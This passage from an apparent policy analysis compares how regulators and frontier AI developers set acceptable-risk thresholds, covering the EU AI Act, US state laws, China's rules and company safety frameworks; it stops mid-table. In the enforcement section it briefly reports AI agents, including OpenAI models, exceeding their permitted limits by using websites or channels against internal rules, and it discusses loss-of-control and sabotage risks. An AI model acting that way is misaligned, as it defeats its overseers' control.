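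National regulators disagree, however. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit on transporting dangerous substances that makes a yearly probability of 10⁻⁴ unacceptable. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels makes 10⁻⁹ unacceptable. The difference in activities alone hardly explains a 100,000-fold gap. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency also found significant differences between the criteria of seven EU countries. The argument therefore supports a common limit within each country, and an international limit only if governments can agree on one.

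Setting the same limit for every system may also be a mistake. In the earlier example, the right limit was society's gain divided by its loss, so a system that speeds up drug discovery should have a more lenient limit than an equally dangerous system that writes advertisements. A regulator could set different limits for different classes of system, but developers would then have a reason to argue that their systems belong in the most lenient class.

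### Motivated reasoning

A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model wants to release it. Deciding how much risk is acceptable leaves plenty of room for judgement, and even honest people often judge evidence too generously when it supports the answer they want. Someone who gains nothing from the release is less likely to make this mistake.

A developer can remove some of the temptation to set a lenient limit on its own, by fixing the limit before the test results arrive. But if the developer can also change the limit, it will be tempted to loosen it as soon as meeting it might delay a product. This supports giving someone outside the company control over changes, even if the company wrote the original limit.

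A fixed limit also gives developers a reason to keep their risk estimates low. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that companies could use the uncertainty in these estimates to get the results they want. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use more assessors, from more varied backgrounds and from outside the company.

They also suggest giving each assessor only one part of the problem. For a biological attack, one person would estimate how much the model helps an attacker plan. Others would cover acquiring the pathogen, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. No assessor could easily tell whether their own answer would push the total over the limit. This would not help if all five had the same bias. If the total is the product of five probabilities and each assessor's figure is 20% too low, the total is about 67% too low.

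A regulator that sets a strict limit but accepts the developer's estimates may therefore achieve little. The FAA had a similar weakness with the 737 MAX, because it could not properly check Boeing's classification of the failure. Koessler and colleagues think AI regulators might have to make their own risk estimates, which would take considerable expertise.

### What developers know

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers are best placed to come up with new safety practices.

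Developers' knowledge is a good reason to let them choose their methods, but a weaker reason to let them choose how much risk to accept. It helps them judge which tests will reveal a dangerous capability and which safeguards will work, but not how much danger other people should have to live with. Developers also have only part of the information about how likely harm is. Koessler and colleagues note that governments hold intelligence on society's weak points and on how many malicious actors there are, what they can do and what they want.

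A regulator that doesn't know what safeguards cost or achieve might set a limit that no developer can meet or that every developer already meets. It could avoid this by requiring developers to share what they know, while still setting the limit itself.

A lack of staff is harder to fix. An understaffed regulator can publish a limit, but it can't check whether companies comply. This is a reason to expect less from the regulator's limit until it can hire more experts or bring in outside reviewers. The staff shortage doesn't make the developer's own limit any better, because somebody would still have to check compliance with that.

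### Speed, uncertainty and bad numbers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took five years to settle its safety goals. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time, so detailed tests written by a regulator could be out of date before they took effect.

The accepted level of risk need not change so quickly. A new model may require new tests and different capability thresholds, but it does not change how many deaths the public is willing to risk for a given benefit. Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds "future-proof" because regulators can set them without specifying safety measures. Speed is therefore mainly an argument for letting developers choose methods and proxies. Until a regulator acts, though, the developer has to use some limit, and Koessler and colleagues would prefer that it define its own rather than have none.

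Poor risk estimates are another reason for regulators not to set the objectives themselves. Nobody can yet list all the ways a frontier system might cause harm. A regulator that set a limit of 10⁻⁷ today would be asking developers to prove something they cannot reliably measure. But a developer that chose the same limit would have the same difficulty.

The uncertainty supports relying on capability thresholds for now, and developers are likely to write those because they run most of the tests. But a capability threshold allows whatever risk a model poses below it, so developers can end up also choosing how much risk to accept, without saying so. A regulator could reduce this problem by stating even a rough limit on risk and asking each developer to explain why its capability thresholds should keep risk within that limit.

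A number chosen too early might also be hard to get rid of. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, for example, still depends on a figure that regulators chose for convenience. If an early limit for AI were too lenient, developers could cite it as proof that they had done enough. If it were too strict, it could keep useful systems off the market for years.

However, regulators can revise their numbers. In 2016 the FAA replaced separate limits of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for explosive debris, toxic release and blast from American rocket launches with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three together. The change simplified licensing but left the total almost unchanged, so it doesn't show that regulators readily correct a badly wrong limit. A developer could correct its own limit faster, but could also relax it for commercial reasons. The danger of a bad number is a better argument for a provisional limit with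 a fixed review date than for leaving the choice to developers.

### Principles, rules and early commitments

Regulators can also leave some of the choice to developers by writing general principles instead of specific rules. Schuett and colleagues give "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle. A rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities according to a particular protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier and less expensive to enforce, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles are more adaptable, and they suit a regulator that does not yet know exactly what developers should do.

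Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles while regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them. They add that governments should urgently build up their regulators' expertise in the meantime, and that requirements should probably become more specific over time. The recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. It also assumes that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. They accept that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

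Those assumptions are mostly about methods. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which is a reason not to let developers decide how much risk to accept. Oversight only partly solves this, because an inspector can't tell whether a system is "safe and secure" without knowing roughly how safe it has to be. If the regulator gives no guidance, the developer's interpretation becomes the starting point. A regulator can avoid this by specifying how much risk is acceptable while staying flexible about methods.

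Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for making commitments early and improving them later, because mature risk management could take decades to develop. Nuclear risk assessments focus on accidents that damage the reactor core, but concerns about AI range from political manipulation to systems that escape human control. Even for biological and chemical weapons alone, an assessor would need to know which weapons and attackers AI could help, how much it could help them, and how to stop them from stealing the model. Solid answers might not come until dangerous systems already exist.

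Some people would delay AI development until risk management matures, while others would delay regulation until then. Karnofsky finds both options unappealing because the wait could be long. He prefers "if-then commitments", which tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Early versions would be rough, like a first software release, and companies would improve them with experience. He suggests that critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve open questions.

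This is a strong argument for trying out tests and safeguards early. If a test misses a capability or users find a way around a safeguard, the company can learn from the failure and fix it. But it can't learn this way whether a 10⁻⁷ yearly chance of mass death was the right risk to accept, because it would expect a year without a catastrophe at either 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻³. Frequent revisions are not necessarily a good sign, since a company could use them to weaken its commitments.

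### Doing without preset limits

Aven and Vinnem (2005), in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, doubted that anyone needed to fix a risk limit in advance, although the Norwegian offshore industry commonly held that risk analysis made little sense without one. They proposed basing decisions on cost-effectiveness in a broad sense instead, which is closer to the British ALARP principle, though not identical.

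If each case were weighed separately, a company would have no fixed limit to aim just below, and it could not stop looking for improvements merely because it had met a target. But the decision could depend on who did the weighing. Suppose the firm in the earlier example could spend $50 million on a safeguard that lowered the probability of the $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.9%. The safeguard would be worth the cost to society, because it would save an expected $100 million. A firm that paid only 5% of the damage would decide against it, because it would save just $5 million.

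The conflict of interest that Abrahamsen and Aven identified therefore remains even without a preset limit. Their conclusion is compatible with the earlier proposal, which Aven also co-wrote, because they argued only that the authorities should write any criteria that are used. Weighing each case separately would also make it easier for a developer to justify a release after seeing the results, since there would be no earlier limit to hold it to.

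### What risk would the public accept?

If legitimacy depends partly on public consent, surveys could help by asking people directly how much risk they would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports the results of a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. The article paraphrases the questions as follows:

- Would people expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation? 94% did.
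- Would they accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years? Half would not accept even that much risk.
- Would they support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%? 80% would, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay.

These answers are hard to turn into a limit. If the other half of the sample would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe, then at least 44% of respondents both accepted that risk and expected aviation-level safety. Some may have been thinking of everyday AI products when they answered the question about aviation. Answers about small probabilities can also change with the wording of the question.

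The aviation standard is ambiguous when applied to AI. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, but an AI system has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If a system held a billion conversations a day, a limit of 1 in 30 million per conversation would allow about 33 deaths a day. A limit of 1 in 30 million per year for the whole system would be far stricter.

Noetel's claim that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation also needs careful interpretation. Aviation causes about 150 deaths a year, so the claim implies an average of 600,000 deaths a year from AI. That figure is based on forecasts of a possible catastrophe by 2100, not on past deaths, and Noetel reports that forecasters' estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe range from 2% to 12%.

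Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Many also doubted that their government would do enough. When asked to choose, 74% were more worried that it would regulate AI too little than too much.

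## What do AI laws decide themselves, and what do they leave to developers?

Most AI laws define the harms that matter but let developers decide how much risk to accept. Legislators can also set the limit themselves. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*). A company cannot defend a banned app by arguing that few people will misuse it. Neither the Act nor the laws of California, New York and Illinois set a similar limit on the chance that a frontier model contributes to mass deaths.

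The table shows who makes each of the four choices. In the AI Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that shows providers of general-purpose models how to comply with the Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that publishes voluntary guidance.

| Law or guidance | Harms that count | Risk accepted | Proxy | After a breach |
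|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Legislature | Provider, though authorities can overrule it | Provider, possibly following a standard | Provider must reduce the risk; authorities can withdraw the system |
| EU, frontier models | Legislature, with detail in the Code | Provider, which must justify its choice | Provider, within the Code's rules on form | Signatories of the Code must not go ahead; the Commission can order safeguards or a recall |
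| California, New York, Illinois | Legislature | Developer | Developer | Developer chooses its response in advance; the state can fine it for not following its own plan |
| NIST guidance | Organisation, with advice from NIST | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation |
| China, public chatbots | State | State | State | State can refuse registration |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act regulates AI systems separately from the general-purpose models inside them. The systems it classes as high-risk include software that screens job applicants and safety components of machinery. Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. Article 9 affects a frontier model only when someone builds the model into a high-risk system.

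The European Commission's *Article 9* requires that the risk remaining from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who judges or by what standard. In practice the provider judges first, because it is responsible for complying with the Act. A company that makes hiring software also certifies its own product, so no outside body has to agree with its judgement before the product goes on sale.

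Article 9 limits the provider's discretion by requiring it to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". This wording does not mention cost. Read literally, it is stricter than ALARP, because a provider could not reject a feasible measure for costing too much.

Legal scholars have tried to make the Act's standard of acceptable risk more workable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, written while the law was still a draft, called the Commission's approach to acceptability unworkable and recommended adding reasonableness, a comparison of costs and benefits, and guidance from regulators. The final text narrowed the draft's "any" residual risk to "relevant" residual risk, but it still gives no test of acceptability. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptability using precaution, proportionality and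 ALARP (reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable), though courts and regulators do not have to accept that reading.

Under Article 82, a national authority can overrule the provider and order changes even to a system that complies with the Act, if it finds that the system still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. For self-certified products, though, the authority normally gets involved only after the product is on sale.

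A technical standard may determine more than Article 9 does. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a risk management standard for high-risk systems, prEN 18228. If the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The drafters could set limits on risk, but a single limit would hardly suit both exam-marking software and industrial machinery. They could instead have each provider write its own criteria, as ISO 14971 does for medical devices, but that might once again give companies more discretion than the law does.

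A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Frontier models in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is the risk that the most capable models will cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers must test these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The article sets no limit on risk and, unlike Article 9, doesn't require the remaining risk to be acceptable.

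The Code of Practice fills part of this gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all. A provider that has not signed must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

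In the safety and security chapter, signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria", in the wording quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and to deciding on that basis whether to go ahead with a model. The detailed measures work as follows:

1. The provider identifies the systemic risks. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
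2. For each of those four, it defines tiers based on what the model can do. It may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify why this method keeps the risks acceptable.
4. It applies the tiers with a safety margin, to allow for errors in the tests and safeguards that may work less well than expected.
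5. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access.

The Code therefore settles much of the first choice, the form of the proxy and what must happen when the risk is too high, but it lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable. One provider could decide that a model may help trained chemists but not novices, while another sets a lower limit, and both could satisfy the rules on form.

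The duty to justify the criteria still constrains developers, and Norwegian oil companies do not face it. A written justification gives the regulator something specific to dispute.

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also accept that appropriate measures will often have to match "at least the state of the art", except where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. In a comparison of the Code's requirements with California's, METR (2025), a research organisation that tests frontier models, reads the Code's first commitment as requiring developers to meet and exceed best practice. A provider whose tiers were far more lenient than its competitors' would have trouble defending them under this rule. But a company could use the best tests available and still accept a high risk.

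### What the AI Office can do about weak criteria

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act doesn't expressly let the Office replace a provider's criteria with its own, but the Office can make weak criteria hard to keep.

The AI Office can first demand documents, including the reasoning behind the criteria. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can require access to the model and run its own tests. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Office to a risk. If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to add safeguards. It can also restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it from the EU market.

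Before ordering a provider to act, the AI Office may negotiate with it. If the provider offers during these talks to change its safeguards, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. This might be the Commission's simplest way to tighten one provider's criteria, since the provider would write the stricter wording itself.

The Commission can also fine a provider for breaking the rules or ignoring an order. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

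A provider might define its top tier for cyberattacks to cover only models that could shut down a national power grid unaided. The AI Office probably could not order new safeguards just by criticising that definition, because the Act ties such an order to a concern about actual risk. It would need to show, for example, that the model could help criminals disable hospitals. It could then order safeguards against that without stating what the tier should have been. Several such decisions would give other providers a rough idea of the minimum, much as court judgements clarify a vague statute.

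The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it first used them later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent two sets of formal requests for information. The first set, on safety, security, independent testing and monitoring after release, went to companies including developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second set, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

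The safety requests followed incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permitted limits. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German site Heise, mentions OpenAI models that used websites or communication channels despite internal rules against it. It adds that the Commission was building secure test environments so that it need not rely only on what companies told it. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission also described a scientific panel of 60 experts and new tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

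By October the Commission was reviewing the answers. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) ("European AI law enters the test of practical enforcement") puts the number of companies at more than 30 and says the answers concerned safety and security. Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Arab 48 notes that a request is not a finding of breach. Neither report describes a decision on whether a company's acceptance criteria were strict enough.

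Campaigners want the Commission to act quickly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that signed an open letter on enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". If the Commission never questions a provider's criteria, the duty to justify them could become a formality.

### California, New York and Illinois

American states leave more of the choice of safety objectives to developers than the EU does. California's SB 53 was the model for the other two laws. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In its analysis, a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower" and said it relies on transparency.

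SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in detail. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
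- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law's definition determines which harms count. It excludes deaths spread over separate incidents and risks from information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere. The second exclusion in effect makes the law's baseline a world without the model.

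The definition determines what developers have to write about, but it doesn't make it illegal to create a catastrophic risk. A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer". The law doesn't specify where those thresholds should be, or how likely a catastrophe must be before the developer has to stop.

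The state then enforces what the developer has written. Its attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". For a developer that barely meets the revenue condition, each penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

As a result, developers that set strict objectives take on more legal risk than developers that set lenient ones. Suppose one company promises to keep the yearly probability of catastrophe below 10⁻⁷ and releases a model whose probability is 2 × 10⁻⁷. Another promises only to stay below 10⁻³ and releases a model whose probability is 5 × 10⁻⁴. The first company has broken its own framework and could face a penalty, while the second has complied, even though its model is 2,500 times more likely to cause a catastrophe. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to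 promise little or to use vague wording.

A developer can also change what its framework promises without anyone's approval, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If a developer expects its next model to cross a threshold, it can raise the threshold first. Having to publish the change makes this embarrassing, and the law prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no standard for a good justification.

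The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor negotiated changes, signed the law in December 2025 and signed the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law drops the prohibition and follows SB 53 closely.

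The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs in some ways. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten subjects, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting requirements. The office could perhaps require developers to explain their thresholds, but nothing in the text clearly lets it choose the thresholds itself. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked in October 2026, still gives the thresholds as those "used by the large frontier developer".

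Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, with the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same ten subjects and penalties as high as New York's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but does not require developers to have a framework until 2028.

### What the Illinois audit tests

The main addition in Illinois is a yearly independent audit, which no other state had required, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit responds to a common complaint about California's law. ARI, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California had no systematic way to find out whether developers kept their promises, and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

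The audit tests whether the developer complied with its framework and the law's other transparency requirements, not whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for an "audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor may also recommend improvements, but the law asks only for recommendations on how to ensure compliance.

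Such an audit could still find serious problems, such as that the developer skipped a test it had promised, that its framework left out one of the ten subjects, or that the managers responsible for safety had no authority to delay a release. The auditor is also allowed to see the unredacted documents, which the public is not.

The law mentions adequacy once, where it requires a framework to cover how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model. An auditor can therefore check that the review took place and followed the developer's procedure, but the developer still decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

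The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as medical device makers do with notified bodies. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer can be penalised for not having an audit but not for an unfavourable report alone, though the attorney general could use the report as evidence in a case.

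Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* finds no equivalent audit in California's or New York's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May 2026, would add one to New York's. Its auditors would also report where a framework needed more "clarity and detail" for anyone to judge compliance. This would discourage vague promises, but a lenient threshold would still pass if it were clearly written.

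### Voluntary US guidance, the UK and China

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, helps organisations identify and manage AI risks but expressly does not prescribe how much risk they should tolerate. It refers them to existing legal or industry limits and, where there are none, advises them to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It also recommends that development and deployment stop safely if catastrophic risks are present, until those risks can be sufficiently managed. Ignoring this recommendation breaks no law, and each company decides for itself when a risk has become catastrophic.

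In the UK, no statute sets safety objectives for frontier AI. Existing regulators apply broad principles such as safety and fairness within their own fields. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but can't block a release. Developers in the UK choose their own objectives, subject to general law and any commitments they made at the Seoul summit.

China has set numerical thresholds, but for different harms. Companies must register many public chatbots with the authorities. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 sets the passing scores for the safety assessment. At least 90% of a sample of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse. The listed harms include political content that the state forbids, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The state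 has thus chosen the harms, the proxy and the pass mark. Testers can measure these scores easily because they can generate thousands of answers in a day, but they cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe by sampling. China's guidance on more severe dangers, such as weapons and loss of human control, is voluntary.

### A lax threshold that the developer keeps

The difference between these laws is clearest when a developer sets a bad threshold and follows it. Suppose a large developer's framework requires safeguards only for models that could help a novice kill a million people. The developer's tests show that a new model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent that could kill several hundred people in a crowded station. The model is below the threshold, so the developer releases it everywhere without safeguards. The developer has published the framework and an accurate summary of the tests.

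In California, this is probably not a breach, although the risk may well be catastrophic under the law's definition, whose threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The penalties apply to missing or non-compliant documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework, but not to creating a catastrophic risk.

One of the attorney general's two possible arguments is that the framework is not a "compliant document". The law requires it to describe thresholds that identify whether a model "could pose a catastrophic risk", and a threshold of a million deaths cannot identify a risk to several hundred people. The developer would reply that it only has to describe how it "approaches" the subject, and has done so. This reply fits the law's wording better, since the law leaves the thresholds to the developer, but a court might refuse to accept a threshold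 that defeated the purpose of having one.

The other argument, that the developer misled the public, could succeed if the developer had announced that the model posed no catastrophic risk because it was below the threshold. The developer could defend that statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If the developer had openly admitted that the model might help someone kill hundreds of people, there would be no misleading statement to punish.

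New York's law would probably give the same result from January 2027. The developer would have to describe its threshold in more detail but would not have to make it stricter. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could correctly report that the developer had substantially complied. In all three states, victims could still sue under other laws after an attack. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, for example, confirms that the RAISE Act's duties do not replace duties under other law.

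In the EU, the developer would probably be in breach of Article 55, because it found a serious risk and did nothing about it. The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks does not depend on the developer's own threshold. If the developer had signed the Code, it would also have failed to justify how its tiers kept the risk acceptable; otherwise, it would have to convince the Commission that it had complied in some other adequate way.

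The case would be harder if the developer had installed a simple filter that stopped half of the dangerous requests. The developer could then claim to have mitigated the risk, and Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The AI Office would have to argue that the filter fell short of the state of the art or left a serious systemic risk, which would require deciding how much risk was too much.

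Another New York bill from May 2026 would give a state regulator the same task. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), numbered S10456, would require the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consult academics, developers and civil society, and review the standards every year. A developer that set a threshold of a million deaths would then be in breach if the threshold did not meet the minimum standards, even if the developer had followed it exactly. The bill does not define "unreasonable", so the office would decide how much risk developers could accept.

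## What objectives have frontier AI developers set for themselves?

Before the European and American laws took effect, frontier developers promised to set their own objectives. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, as well as Mistral AI in France, Naver in South Korea and Zhipu in China. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

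According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework. The framework would give the thresholds at which the company would deem a severe risk intolerable unless mitigated, and the steps it would take to stay below them. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold.

The commitments therefore mostly settled what happens when a risk is too high, but each company could still decide what form its thresholds took and where to set them. Each company would also judge for itself whether its safeguards had brought a risk back below the threshold.

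METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that by December 2025, twenty companies had signed and twelve had published frameworks. All twelve frameworks described safeguards for deployed models. Nine had capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA described safeguards but had no capability thresholds to determine when stronger ones were needed. These counts record only whether a framework contains an element, so a vague promise to halt counts as much as a firm one.

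### What the largest developers count as safe enough

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July 2026 has four capability thresholds: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in positions where they could commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. Until February 2026, it had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

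Anthropic's recommendations come closest to a safety objective. For known biological weapons, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

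Anthropic uses a different test for its own decisions, which is whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must answer that question and give its reasons in a Risk Report, published every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose much of the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve the decision.

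This is close to the case-by-case weighing that Aven and Vinnem proposed for oil platforms, and it has the same weakness, because the company that earns money from the model also decides how much the benefits are worth. Anthropic makes one firmer promise. If it builds a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

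OpenAI has two frameworks that define the relevant harms differently. One of them, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It closely tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked this way, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, which would exclude damage that builds up slowly and can be repaired.

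OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each capability. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

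OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework follows California's definition of catastrophic risk, so it includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Yet its second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the older framework's High and Critical thresholds word for word.

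OpenAI lowered the minimum number of deaths in its definition of the harm it aims to prevent from thousands to just over 50, but it did not change the capability threshold. The same threshold could work for both definitions if OpenAI had originally set it low enough to catch models that might help with small attacks. Otherwise, a model could help someone kill a hundred people with a chemical weapon and still be in the lowest tier. A reviewer would need to see the risk model behind the threshold to know which is the case.

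Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April 2026, relies on Critical Capability Levels, the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. This version adds Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model becomes that dangerous. It also raises the security standard for misuse risks to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which the company makes itself.

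Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could lead to one, in the wording METR quotes. If so, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, it stops development. The word "uniquely" makes this threshold hard to reach, because a model that only makes an attack easier might not count if the attacker could have succeeded with other tools. Meta has lower thresholds for models that give partial help.

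xAI relies more on numbers. Its framework covers malicious use and loss of control, and describes quantitative thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize" to manage risk. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, emphasise quantitative benchmarks much more than most other developers do.

### Biological weapons in four frameworks

The four choices are easiest to compare for biological weapons, which most of the frameworks cover. The table gives each company's threshold for helping people who are not leading experts. The thresholds for Google DeepMind and Meta are the ones METR quoted in December 2025, and Google DeepMind's comes from version 3.0 of its framework.

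| Company | Harm named | Risk accepted | Proxy | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
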